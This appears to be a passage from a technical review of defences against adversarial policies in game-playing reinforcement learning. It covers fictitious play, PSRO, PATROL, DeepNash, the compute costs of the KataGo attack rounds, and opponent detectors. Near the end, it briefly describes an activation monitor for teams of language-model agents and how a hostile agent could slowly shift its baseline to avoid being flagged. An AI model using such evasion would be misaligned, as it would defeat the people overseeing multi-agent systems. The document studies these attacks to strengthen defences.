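In fictitious play, each player repeatedly finds a best response to the average of the opponent's past policies. Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players both start with rock, and both switch to a new shape whenever two replies are equally good. Their histories are identical, so one table describes both.

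| Round | Shape played | Share of rock, paper and scissors so far | Best reply to this average | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Paper | 1/2 |
| 3 | Paper | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | Paper or scissors | 1/3 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | Scissors | 1/4 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 | Scissors | 1/5 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | Scissors or rock | 1/6 |

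The pattern continues, so after 100 rounds the average has an exploitability of 0.01. But the shape a player throws in any single round remains fully exploitable. A developer who uses fictitious play therefore has to deploy the average policy, not the latest one.

Averaging strategies is awkward with neural networks, because averaging two networks' weights does not average their behaviour. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that neural fictitious self-play avoids this problem by training one network to find best responses and another to imitate the average of all past best responses.

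Researchers have also applied the idea to continuous control, in the pursuit-evasion drones and in *DiffFP*. The convergence proof for fictitious play doesn't fully cover these agents, because it assumes that players can find good responses and average them accurately, which a neural network may fail to do.

### Double oracle

Fictitious play can only dilute a bad early policy with later ones, never drop it. Double oracle instead calculates how much weight to give each policy. Each player starts with a small set of strategies. The method finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to those sets, then finds each player's best response to it in the full game and adds that response to the player's set. It repeats these steps until neither player can gain by switching to a best response.

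Here is what happens in rock-paper-scissors when both players start with rock alone.

| Shapes in each player's set | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Best response in the full game | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Each shape a third of the time | Nothing gains | 0 |

Exploitability stays at 1 when paper is added because, with only rock and paper available, both players always choose paper, which loses every round to scissors. It drops to 0 once scissors is added. A developer who stopped after the second row would have concluded that the method was useless.

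In the worst case, double oracle has to add every strategy in the game, as it does here. But *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) cites evidence that equilibria in many games need fewer strategies, depending on factors such as the game's length and how much hidden information is revealed.

Double oracle stops only when even the best reply in the full game gains nothing, so stopping also proves that the policy is unexploitable. This proof requires an exact search for the best response. If the opponent is trained instead, it may gain nothing because its training missed a winning reply.

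### Policy-space response oracles

In a large game, nobody can search for an exact best response. Lanctot and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to find an approximate one. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), treats each trained network as a single strategy in a much smaller game:

1. Each player starts with one policy that acts at random.
2. Every policy of one player meets every policy of the other in simulated games, and the average scores go into a table.
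3. A solver uses the table to give each policy a probability.
4. Each player trains a new network against opponents drawn with those probabilities and adds it to the set. The process then returns to step 2.

Several older methods are special cases of PSRO that differ only in how they weight the opponent's policies.

| Weights on the opponent's policies | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| Everything on the newest policy | Iterated best response, which can go round in circles |
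| Equal weight on all policies | Fictitious play |
| Equilibrium of the table | Double oracle |

If a policy's exact equilibrium weight is zero, new networks never train against it and may not learn to handle the situations it leads to. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy a minimum probability.

Exploitability was measured exactly, using NashConv, in Leduc poker, a small game with six cards and two rounds of betting. PSRO and a faster version that trains several generations in parallel improved more quickly at first than neural fictitious self-play. Their progress then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable. The likely reason is that PSRO picks one complete policy at the start of a hand, while neural fictitious self-play learns a separate mix of actions for each situation, including those late in the hand.

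However, PSRO won more against a set of fixed opponents. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that its networks had learned to recognise and exploit particular flaws in their play. A developer who compared the methods only by these winnings would have picked the more exploitable one.

The parallel version also helped agents cope with unfamiliar partners in a form of Laser Tag. When independently trained agents from different runs played together, their combined score was 34% to 72% lower, depending on the map, than that of agents that had trained together. With the parallel version, the drop was 5.5% to 15%. But those agents had not trained to exploit each other, and newly trained exploiters still beat the PSRO agents in *Street Fighter II* most of the time.

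Work on the method continues, for example in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026).

### PATROL

Guo and colleagues designed PATROL specifically to resist adversarial policies. It trains K policies for each side at the same time, and most of the experiments used K = 2. In each round, every policy trains against whichever opponent in the current population does best against it. At the end, the policies play one another, and the strongest on each side becomes the final agent for that side.

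The method tries to shrink a gap that can be written for pair k as

G_k = max_j V(μ_j, ν_k) − min_j V(μ_k, ν_j)

This has the same form as NashConv, except that the maximum and minimum cover only the policies in the population. If the population contained every possible policy, a gap of zero would mean the pair was an equilibrium.

Guo and colleagues first tested PATROL on seven toy games with known solutions. One was matching pennies. In the other six, each player picks a number, and a formula gives the score. For example, one player picks x to minimize x² − y² − 2x, and the other picks y to maximize it. The equilibrium is x = 1 and y = 0. PATROL reached the known solution in all seven games, while the self-play methods and fictitious play often failed to converge.

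Two details weaken this result. Fictitious play was among the methods that failed at matching pennies, although its average policy provably converges there, so the test may have measured its latest policy instead or stopped too early. In one of the two hardest games, the listed solution is only a local equilibrium. The score is x³ − 9x² − 2x³y², with x and y each between −50 and 50, and the listed solution of x = 6 and y = 0 gives −108. PATROL converged to x = 6, but the player choosing x wants a low score and could get −147,500 by switching to x = −50.

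The six larger games were *You Shall Not Pass*, the penalty shootout, humanoid sumo, ant sumo, *Pong* and *StarCraft II*. PATROL agents generally did better than self-play agents. In *StarCraft II*, for instance, one PATROL agent won 76% of games against a self-play opponent and 52% against its PATROL partner. The figures for humanoid sumo are harder to interpret, because the two PATROL agents' win rates against each other add up to 121%.

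Guo and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the finished agents, using the 2019 method and the one that rewards the adversary for disrupting the victim's actions. On average, neither attack did better against a PATROL agent than the agent's own training partner had, as expected at an equilibrium, where the partner is already a best response. Against self-play agents, the 2019 attack did do better than the training partner. PATROL had a clear advantage in every game except ant sumo, where attacks rarely work against any victim.

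PATROL took about 1.8 times as long to train as self-play, or 41.5 hours instead of 24 in *You Shall Not Pass*.

### Is PATROL's robustness proved?

Guo and colleagues call PATROL a provable defence because of a theorem that no opponent can do more than ε better against its final policy than that policy's own partner does. Here ε is the error in the network that estimates V, and it shrinks as the network learns from more games.

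The proof assumes that V changes smoothly with the policies, that the learning rate stays within certain bounds, and that the value network becomes accurate. To support the last assumption, Guo and colleagues cite a result that a large enough network can approximate any function, but training may not find such a network.

One step of the proof is hard to justify. It applies an inequality derived for a single small training update to the whole distance between the current policy and the equilibrium. That would be valid if V were concave in the first player's policy, so that improvements always led towards a single peak. But the theorem is meant to cover games without this property, where even finding a local equilibrium is computationally hard in general, as Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*.

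The proof also assumes that K is large enough for the population to include the best possible opponent. It doesn't show how to calculate that size, and a population of two can easily be too small. Suppose that in matching pennies both policies on the matching side always show heads and both policies on the other side always show tails. All the scores are the same, so the gap G is zero, but the matching player could switch to tails and go from losing every game to winning every game. Training would soon move the players away from this position, but the example shows that a gap of zero within the population doesn't establish an equilibrium.

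Guo and colleagues varied K, the number of policy pairs, in *You Shall Not Pass*. One side's win rate against a self-play agent was 33% with one pair, 42% with two and 44% with three, so the third pair added little strength against that agent. The test didn't measure whether larger populations make an agent harder to exploit.

The attacks were reasonably long for the robots, at about 30 million steps, compared with 20 million in the 2019 study. They were shorter in *Pong*, at 7 million, and in *StarCraft II*, at about 1 million. A short attack can miss a serious weakness, as shown in Go, where the cyclic adversary's breakthrough came late. The comparison with the training partner also uses the attacker's average over repeated runs, although a real attacker could keep the best run.

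Even if the theorem is sound, it doesn't ensure any particular win rate, because the value of the game may be low. Guo and colleagues also say that the guarantee does not extend to games where players take turns, such as Go.

### A slow victim and a fast adversary

Liu and colleagues point out that a defender doesn't need a full equilibrium, because that would make the adversary unexploitable too, and the defender only cares about the victim. Their method therefore tries to improve the victim's worst case directly.

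In the simplest version, the adversary finds a best response to the current victim. The victim then takes one small training step against that adversary, and the adversary finds a new best response. Because the victim changes little at each step, it can't adapt too much to a single opponent, as it does when each side trains fully before the other takes its turn. Finding a complete best response for every small step takes a lot of compute, so a second version trains both sides together but gives the adversary a much higher learning rate, which keeps it close to a best response.

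Liu and colleagues compared the first version, which has a slow victim, with four ordinary training schemes in rock-paper-scissors. Both players took small steps in two of these schemes and jumped to their best responses in the other two. None of the four reached low exploitability, while the first version's exploitability came close to zero.

They also proved that, averaged over a training run, the victim's exploitability comes within any chosen error δ of the lowest possible. The number of steps needed grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, and in the simplest version it is proportional to 1/δ². In the second version, the victim's learning rate is proportional to δ⁸ and the adversary's to δ⁴. With δ = 0.1, the adversary's rate would be about 10,000 times the victim's, ignoring constants.

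This guarantee also depends on conditions that large games don't meet:

- The policy has to be a table with a separate probability for each action in each state, which rules out neural networks.
- The theorem describes the average over a training run, so a developer would have to pick one of the run's policies at random. The final policy could be worse.
- Games have to start often enough from all the states that matter. The bound contains a ratio between how often play visits a state and how often games begin there. Every game of Go begins with an empty board, so the ratio is infinite and the theorem sets no limit on the training needed.

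Liu and colleagues could calculate exploitability exactly in Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck. The version with exact best responses learned fastest and ended up least exploitable. The version with two learning rates came close when the rates were far enough apart.

A harder test was sumo between simulated robots. The adversary sometimes had only partial control of the victim's opponent. With 30% control, for example, it chose 30% of the opponent's actions, and the opponent's normal policy chose the rest. The table gives the adversary's score, which counts a draw as half a win.

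| Adversary's control during the victim's training | Score in a 30% attack | Score in a 70% attack | Score in a 100% attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 70% | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

With full control, the adversary scored 0.90 against the undefended victim and 0.50 against the best-defended one. This is a very good result, because equilibrium play would also hold an opponent to 0.50 in an evenly matched contest. The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, two-thirds as many as the victims' 30 million, whereas less than 3% was enough to beat the robots in 2019. A longer or different attack might still do better. The defence works less well if the developer underestimates the attacker: an adversary with full control scored 0.71 against a victim trained for 30% control.

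### Regret minimisation in poker

Poker researchers usually approach equilibrium through regret. A player's regret is how much more it would have scored by using the best single policy in every past round instead of the policies it actually used. Write μ_t and ν_t for the players' policies in round t, and μ̄ and ν̄ for their averages over T rounds. The players' regrets are

R₁ = max_μ Σ_t V(μ, ν_t) − Σ_t V(μ_t, ν_t)

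R₂ = Σ_t V(μ_t, ν_t) − min_ν Σ_t V(μ_t, ν)

When we add these, the actual scores cancel. Dividing by T leaves

(R₁ + R₂) / T = max_μ V(μ, ν̄) − min_ν V(μ̄, ν) = NashConv(μ̄, ν̄)

If both players' regret per round shrinks to zero, their average policies approach an equilibrium. Neither player has to calculate an equilibrium or know that the other is trying to reach one.

A simple way to reduce regret is regret matching, which chooses each action with probability proportional to how much the player regrets not having taken it. Suppose a player throws rock and loses to paper. Paper would have scored 1 point more, and scissors 2 points more. In the next round, the player throws paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

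Counterfactual regret minimisation applies this rule separately at every decision in a longer game. Its inventors proved that low regret at every decision means low regret overall. But the method has to store regrets for every situation a player can face. According to Perolat and colleagues, compression has extended the method to games with about 10^14 situations, roughly the size of two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes.

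One shortcut for larger games is to solve a simplified version with fewer hands or bet sizes, but the guarantee then covers only that version. Lisý and Bowling showed that this can fail badly when an attacker uses bet sizes the program has not learned. Another shortcut is to replace the table with neural networks. The networks must then also represent the average policy, which requires storing many old policies or training an approximation that adds its own errors.

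### DeepNash and Stratego

DeepNash, Perolat and colleagues' Stratego program, approaches equilibrium without averaging. In Stratego, two players each arrange 40 pieces in secret and then try to capture the other's flag. Each player has more than 10^33 possible starting arrangements, far too many for a table of regrets.

The method changes the game's rewards to stop the players' policies from cycling during training. It penalises each player for moving away from a reference policy π_ref. When a player takes an action a that its policy chooses with probability π(a), its reward falls by η · log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) and the opponent's rises by the same amount, where η sets the strength of the penalty. Training in the changed game settles on a single policy for each player, which becomes the new reference policy, and the process repeats.

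In one example, both players in matching pennies start by playing heads 99.9% of the time, with η = 0.2. Perolat and colleagues give the result of the first repetition, and solving the same equations gives the next two.

| Repetition | Matching player's share of heads | Other player's share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 89.6% | 26.3% |
| 2 | 47% | 39% |
| 3 | 48% | 50% |

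The policies themselves approach the equilibrium of 50%, so there is no need to store an average. Perolat and colleagues cite a proof that this happens in two-player zero-sum games when training finds each settling point exactly. DeepNash uses a neural network and stops each repetition after a fixed number of training steps, so it only approximates the process in the proof.

DeepNash's developers did not measure its exploitability in Stratego, because that would require finding a best response, which they consider computationally intractable. Instead, they tested it against eight existing programs and against people on an online games server. It won at least 97% of its games against each program and 42 of 50 ranked games against people, reaching third place in the server's rankings.

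The finished program also needed repairs outside the equilibrium method. The network gave small probabilities to obvious blunders, so an opponent could make harmless moves until one occurred. A player with a 0.1% chance of blundering on each move has a 63% chance of blundering at least once in 1,000 moves. Perolat and colleagues therefore removed moves with a probability below 3%. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who worked on the project, found further mistakes in successive versions, and the team added a rule to filter out moves that looked clearly bad. Like the additions to KataGo's training, these repairs addressed weaknesses that people had noticed.

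### Human opponents as a test

A newer Stratego program, Ataraxos, faced a tougher test against humans. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) also penalise large changes in the policy to prevent circling. They start with a strong penalty and large training steps, then reduce both during training. During a game, Ataraxos uses a second network to guess the hidden pieces and searches ahead before each move. Training cost only a few thousand dollars.

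Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won more Stratego titles than anyone else. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, and the games took place over three weeks to give him time to look for weaknesses. He also earned extra money for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1.

This is better evidence than an ordinary match, because Niemeijer could study a fixed opponent, as an adversary does. But Niemeijer had only 20 games, whereas an adversary trained by reinforcement learning can play millions and try strategies that no sensible person would consider. Pelrine learned to beat KataGo by hand only after studying an adversary's games.

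Strong results against people also don't show that training must aim at equilibrium. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with hidden information, using ordinary self-play and a reward only for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and it ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month trial. To find out whether Ataraxos is harder to exploit than an agent trained this way, researchers would have to train a new adversary against each finished agent.

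## How much compute does it take to cover a strategy space?

Training against adversaries can make a victim robust only if the developer has enough compute to find enough of them. The total needed depends on how much compute each new attack takes to find and how many different attacks the game allows. In the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, finding attacks took about 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Nobody knows how many attacks a Go program would need to train against, and the mathematical bounds on that number are far too large to be useful for planning.

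### The cost of nine rounds

Tseng and colleagues recorded the compute that each side used in each round.

| Round | Victim's training (GPU-days) | Adversary's training (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 |

Most of the gap comes from the length of training. The adversaries trained for 3,587 million steps and the victims for 256 million. A victim starts each round as a strong player and meets the attack in almost a fifth of its games, while the adversary has to find, by trial and error, an attack that still works.

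The ratio of 18 is approximate, because both sides wasted some compute. The first victim kept training long after it had stopped improving, and the fourth adversary trained for 420 GPU-days against an early version of its victim. The researchers later thought they could have skipped that training. But the sixth and eighth adversaries were weak and trained only briefly, and stronger attacks in those rounds would have taken more compute.

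A developer who repeats this process needs compute to train both the agent and its adversaries. An average round took about 600 GPU-days, and training the original KataGo network took 21,681, so about 36 rounds, four times as many as the experiment ran, would use as much compute as the original training. If every round used as much as the ninth, the same compute would cover only about 20. Even 36 rounds might not be enough, since the later rounds seemed to add little general protection.

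KataGo's defence used far less compute, because its developer started training games from attack positions that other people had found. By Tseng and colleagues' estimates, KataGo's training used about 18,400 GPU-days between December 2022 and May 2024. If 0.3% of that went to games from attack positions, the defence used about 55 GPU-days. The four adversaries that researchers trained against KataGo networks from this period used over 4,200 GPU-days. This rough comparison leaves out the time people spent writing the positions.

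### Two ways to count an attack

The ninth adversary started from the eighth, and so on back to the original cyclic adversary. The whole chain took 7,337 GPU-days, or 26% of the final victim's compute. The ninth round alone took 1,005 GPU-days, or under 4%. The table gives both figures for the main Go attacks, along with each figure's share of the victim's compute.

| Adversary | Victim | Total cost in GPU-days | Last stage only |
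|---|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic | KataGo, June 2022 | 2,223 (10%) | 2,223 (10%) |
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 1,865 (6%) | About 1,700 (5%) |
| Continuous | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,476 (13%) | 1,098 (3%) |
| Big | KataGo, May 2024 | 3,671 (9%) | 293 (0.7%) |
| Ninth | Final victim of the nine rounds | 7,337 (26%) | 1,005 (3.6%) |
| Atari | Final victim of the nine rounds | 1,401 (5%) | 1,237 (4.4%) |
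| Stall | Final victim of the nine rounds | 2,434 (9%) | 211 (0.7%) |

(The original adversary's share was 14% earlier because Wang and colleagues used a lower estimate of KataGo's compute.)

An attacker starting from scratch would have needed the total, 3,671 GPU-days, to produce the big adversary, but one who already had a copy of the adversary that beat the May 2023 network would have needed only the 293 GPU-days of the last stage. The last-stage figure is also the right one for a developer who has just repaired one weakness and wants to know how soon the next attack might arrive.

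Neither compute figure for the ninth adversary is a good estimate of what an outside attacker would need, because an outsider would not have the earlier victims that this adversary's predecessors trained against. The atari adversary's 1,401 GPU-days are a better guide, though its attack rarely works against deep search.

The 26% also includes some compute twice. The final victim's total of 28,296 GPU-days includes the original cyclic adversary and the first eight adversaries, because the defence depended on them. If we count only the training of the victim's own network, the ninth adversary's share rises to 33%.

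An attack that takes little compute to train doesn't necessarily mean that the victim is weak. The continuous adversary's last stage took almost four times as much compute as the big adversary's, although its victim had received less adversarial training. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the continuous adversary trained against too long a series of opponents and happened to settle on a narrow attack that was hard to improve. The passing attack took the least compute, about 0.1% of KataGo's, and the weakness it exploited was also the easiest to repair.

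Search by the victim can increase the compute an attack requires. The atari adversary needed slightly more than four times as much compute to succeed against a victim using 1,024 visits as against one using 256, largely because each training game took longer to play. An attacker doesn't need the extra compute if an attack learned against a shallow search also works against a deep one, as the big and ninth adversaries' attacks did.

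### How the number of strategies grows

A pure strategy is a complete plan that fixes one action for every situation a player could face. Suppose that in each round of a game, two players choose between two actions at the same time and then see each other's choice. Before round t, the opponent could have produced any of 2^(t − 1) sequences of choices, and the plan needs an action for each. Over T rounds this makes 2^T − 1 situations with two options each, so the number of pure strategies is

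2^(2^T − 1)

| Rounds | Situations to plan for | Pure strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 31 | About 2 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | About 10^308 |

If the players could not see each other's choices, the ten-round game would have only 1,024 pure strategies, so most of the growth comes from players being able to react to each other. Czarnecki and colleagues report that even tic-tac-toe, which lasts at most nine moves, has more than 10^567 pure strategies that behave differently.

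A developer doesn't have to train against each of these strategies separately. Most are very weak or differ from others only in positions that rarely arise, and a neural network can learn one response that works in many similar positions. The number of strategies still matters because the worst-case guarantees for some training methods depend on it.

### How many rounds double oracle can need

Double oracle, which adds a best response in every round, cannot run for more rounds than there are pure strategies, because each round before the last adds at least one new strategy. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) showed in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that it sometimes comes close to this limit.

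In one game, two players each choose a number. The higher number wins one point, or two points if it is higher by exactly one. The equilibrium is for both players to choose the highest number allowed. But if both start with 0, the best response is 1, which earns two points. The best response to 1 is 2, and so on. The method moves up one number at a time, and each player's exploitability stays at two points until both reach the top.

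Now suppose the players pick their numbers one binary digit at a time, without seeing each other's choices. Twenty digits give about a million numbers, and from a random start the method would typically need hundreds of thousands of rounds. The rules are still short and the solution is a single pure strategy, so the large number of rounds isn't caused by complexity in the game or its equilibrium.

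An approximate equilibrium sometimes takes far less compute to find than an exact one. In another of Zhang and Sandholm's games, one player writes a string of binary digits and the other tries to guess it. With 20 digits, an exact equilibrium requires about a million strings, but after 200 rounds of double oracle, neither player can gain more than a few hundredths of a point by switching strategies.

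Zhang and Sandholm designed these games to be difficult. They note that in practice, tens or hundreds of rounds have been enough for strong play, even in games too large to enumerate. However, an agent that plays well can still be highly exploitable.

*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* shows that double oracle shares its bad cases with every rule that chooses training opponents using only the results of games between existing policies. For any such rule, there is a game with N pure strategies in which training either never reaches an equilibrium or takes at least N − 1 rounds. If the equilibrium of that game uses S strategies, a different choice of opponents would reach it in at most S + 2 rounds, but making that choice requires knowing the results for strategies that nobody has trained yet.

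### The cost of each round

Every round also requires finding a best response, which can be hard in itself. Zhang and Sandholm note that this problem is PSPACE-complete in games with hidden information, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. No efficient method is known for PSPACE-complete problems. Go has no hidden information, but it has too many positions for an exact search.

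The number of games needed can also grow exponentially. In *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games*, Tang, Dinh and colleagues (2023) studied a version of double oracle that solves each restricted game to a shrinking margin of error. Because the margin shrinks exponentially, this version can need a number of samples exponential in the number of situations a player can distinguish. Their own variant, periodic double oracle, needs only polynomially many. This is a large improvement for small poker games, but a polynomial in the number of Go positions is still far out of reach.

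### How many policies are enough?

Near-equilibrium play can require surprisingly few policies. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved that if the opponent has c pure strategies, a player can come within ε of the best guaranteed score by choosing at random from a list of about

k = ln(c) / (2ε²)

pure strategies. Here ε is a fraction of the range between the lowest and highest possible scores.

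The formula above comes from drawing k strategies at random from an exact equilibrium mix. The chance that a given opposing strategy scores over ε more against this sample than the equilibrium allows is at most e^(−2kε²). With c opposing strategies, the expected number that do so is at most c · e^(−2kε²). When k exceeds the formula's value, this expected number is below 1, so at least one possible sample has no such opponent.

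For the ten-round game, with 10^308 opposing strategies and an error of 5%, the formula gives about 142,000 policies. *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* proves that some games need this many, up to a constant factor.

The theorem shows that a short list exists but not how to find it, since the proof starts from an equilibrium that the developer doesn't have. The theorem also applies to the policies a player mixes, not to the opponents that player trains against. A rock-paper-scissors player who always throws rock breaks even against an equal mix of the three shapes but is fully exploitable. In Go, a perfect policy needs no randomness, so one policy would be enough if anyone could find it.

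The spinning-top model gives a different estimate, of how large the training population needs to be. Czarnecki and colleagues analysed a simplified version in which strategies form layers and every strategy beats all those in lower layers. If the population contains a whole layer, any new policy that beats every member must come from a higher layer, so training is certain to progress. A population that starts near the bottom may therefore need to be as large as the widest layer.

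That number is too large to be a useful target for Go. Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, and all the strategies in a cycle must share a layer, so the population would need more than 10^300 members. Agents that start at a higher skill level, for example by imitating people, may need a far smaller population.

### The price of more opponents

Training against n opponents, as Czempin and Gleave did, multiplies the amount of training by n + 1. In Laser Tag, an agent that trained for 25 million steps against 80 opponents therefore required about 2 billion steps in total. The defence delayed a successful attack by fewer than 15 million steps, so it used more than 130 steps for every step it added to the attack.

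Czempin and Gleave think the amount of compute required is often acceptable. The opponents can train in parallel, and a developer may have much more compute than the likely attackers. Further self-play also usually helps little once an agent has stopped improving, so training against a population of opponents is at least a way to use spare compute.

The compute needed for a larger game depends on how n grows. If n grew in proportion to the number of possible states, the method would quickly become impractical, because there would be more opponents and each would take longer to train. Czempin and Gleave conjecture that n instead grows with the number of high-level strategies. Some video games have an enormous number of states but only a few sensible plans, while some games that fit in a small table are strategically complicated. The difference between the Simple Push and Laser Tag results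 fits this conjecture, but two small games aren't enough to establish how n grows.

The Go experiments suggest a problem with the conjecture. A person would count all the ring attacks as one high-level strategy, but the victims had to learn to resist one version after another. The number of strategies the network treats as different may be what matters, and it could be much larger than the number a person would list.

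### Ways to reduce the cost

Because finding attacks took the most compute in Go, Tseng and colleagues suggest methods that could find them with less. Latent adversarial training alters the network's internal activations to cause mistakes and trains the network to perform well anyway. A developer can calculate harmful changes directly from the weights instead of waiting for an adversary to discover them over many games. However, some of these changes may not correspond to any position that could arise in play, so the network might learn to resist the wrong things. Relaxed adversarial training would let the adversary describe a kind of situation in which the victim would fail, without producing an example. Tseng and colleagues tested neither method in Go.

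Giving the adversary access to the victim's internals might also help. In simulated football, this cut the training an adversary needed by a factor of ten. Nobody has shown that the saving would carry over to Go, but a similar one there would reduce the compute for the nine adversaries from 5,114 GPU-days to about 500, less than twice the compute used for the victims.

Choosing training opponents more carefully can reduce the number of rounds. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles* trains several candidate policies at once and estimates how exploitable the population's best mix would be after adding each one. It keeps the candidate that gives the lowest estimate, along with the best response found while testing it. In 13-card Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes, the new method reached an estimated exploitability of 0.16 after 38 million steps of play. After 154 million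 steps, it had reached 0.05, while ordinary PSRO was still at 0.19.

Czempin and Gleave wondered whether opponents trained to be as different as possible would allow a smaller population. The Goofspiel results give this idea limited support. Rewarding policies for being different lowered the final exploitability for three of the four ways of weighting opponents, but the best result was 0.15, three times the exploitability of the method that tested each addition. These figures are averages of four runs. The exploitability estimates come from trained opponents, so the true values could be higher.

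Other recent work reduces the number of games that PSRO needs. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) points out that filling in the table of results between policies can take more compute than training them. With four players, ten policies each and 1,000 games per combination, one round adds about 3.4 million games to the table, while training a best response takes around 10,000. With two players, the same settings would add only 19,000 games. The paper's method keeps a fixed number of policies, drops a weak one whenever it adds another, and uses results from training instead of separate test games. Dropping old policies could let an agent forget how to beat them.

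*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) trains every player's best response on one shared set of games. In a small poker game, this came close to PSRO's accuracy with far fewer games, as long as the players sometimes made exploratory moves or the method occasionally trained each player separately. Otherwise, the shared games may not include the situations that a best response would exploit. This seriously limits the method's use for finding attacks like the one on KataGo, because rings seldom appear in ordinary games.

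A developer can also make attacks harder to train. Czempin and Gleave suggest limiting how often outsiders can query an agent, though they did not test this. Such a limit could be an obstacle to the Go attack, in which about 300 of the adversary's 600 visits per move query the victim's network. A game in which the adversary makes 100 moves would need some 30,000 queries, and training takes many games. But anyone can download KataGo and query it without limit. If a program is closed, an attacker could train against a similar public one and hope the attack carries over, or learn to play the attack by hand, as Pelrine did.

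## Can an agent detect an adversarial opponent and switch policy?

All the defences so far retrain the agent's main policy, which takes a lot of compute and can make it worse at ordinary play. A developer can instead leave that policy alone and add a detector, which estimates during play whether the opponent is adversarial, and a fallback policy, which the agent switches to if the opponent probably is. Adversaries leave traces that a detector could pick up, and in the robot game *You Shall Not Pass* a good fallback already exists. But no one appears to have published a test of a system that combines the two against an adversarial policy trained to get past it. The best results against adaptive opponents come from small poker games, where the agent can calculate exactly how much it is risking.

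### Traces in the victim's activations

Gleave and colleagues looked for signs of the adversary inside the victim's network. They recorded 128 activations at each of 20,000 time steps while the victim played a normal opponent, then fitted a density model made up of 20 bell-shaped clusters. The model gives any new set of activations a likelihood, which is high near the clusters and low far from them.

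The agent's activations were least likely when it played against the adversary, and slightly more likely when it played against an opponent that moved at random. In most games, normal opponents not used to fit the model produced activations almost as likely as those the original opponent produced. In humanoid sumo, however, they produced activations about as unlikely as the random opponent did, so a detector there could raise alarms against many harmless opponents. Fitting the model to a wider range of opponents might fix this, but it would also make it easier for an adversary to pass as normal.

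Gleave and colleagues used the density model to explain the attack and did not build a detector. Their likelihoods summarise thousands of time steps, whereas a detector has to decide early in a single game.

*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) applies a similar idea to teams of language models. Its method averages the activations from normal runs and flags any agent whose activations are too far from that average. The average can update as the team works, so an undetected hostile agent could gradually shift it. The method updates the average slowly to limit this.

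### A runner that cannot see the blocker

The fallback in *You Shall Not Pass* is the blinded runner described earlier, which Gleave and colleagues call "masked". They made it by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position.

| | Wins against the normal blocker | Wins against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runner | 53% | 14% |
| Masked runner | 22% | 99% |

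Let q be the chance that the blocker is the adversary. The two runners' expected win rates are

ordinary: 0.14q + 0.53(1 − q)

masked: 0.99q + 0.22(1 − q)

Masking adds 0.85 to the win rate against the adversary and takes 0.31 from the win rate against the normal blocker. It therefore pays when 0.85q > 0.31(1 − q), which means

q > 0.31 / 1.16 ≈ 27%

Even without a detector, the runner could protect itself by masking at random. If it masked in 34% of games, it would win about 43% of games against either blocker, up from 14% in its current worst case. The 43% figure applies only to these two blockers, and a new adversary trained against the random mix might do better.

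### False alarms and late detection

With a detector, q becomes the chance that the blocker is adversarial given the detector's observations. Suppose the detector raises an alarm in 90% of games against the adversary and in 10% of games against normal blockers. If 1% of blockers are adversarial, only 8% of alarms are correct. That is well below 27%, so the runner should ignore the alarms.

The table shows what happens if the runner instead puts on the mask at every alarm, assuming alarms come before any harm is done.

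| Share of blockers that are adversarial | Share of alarms that are genuine | Ordinary runner wins | Always-masked runner wins | Switching runner wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 53% | 23% | 50% |
| 5% | 32% | 51% | 26% | 52% |
| 20% | 69% | 45% | 37% | 58% |
| 40% | 86% | 37% | 53% | 66% |

The detector is worth having when adversaries are fairly common. When they are rare, it does slightly more harm than good.

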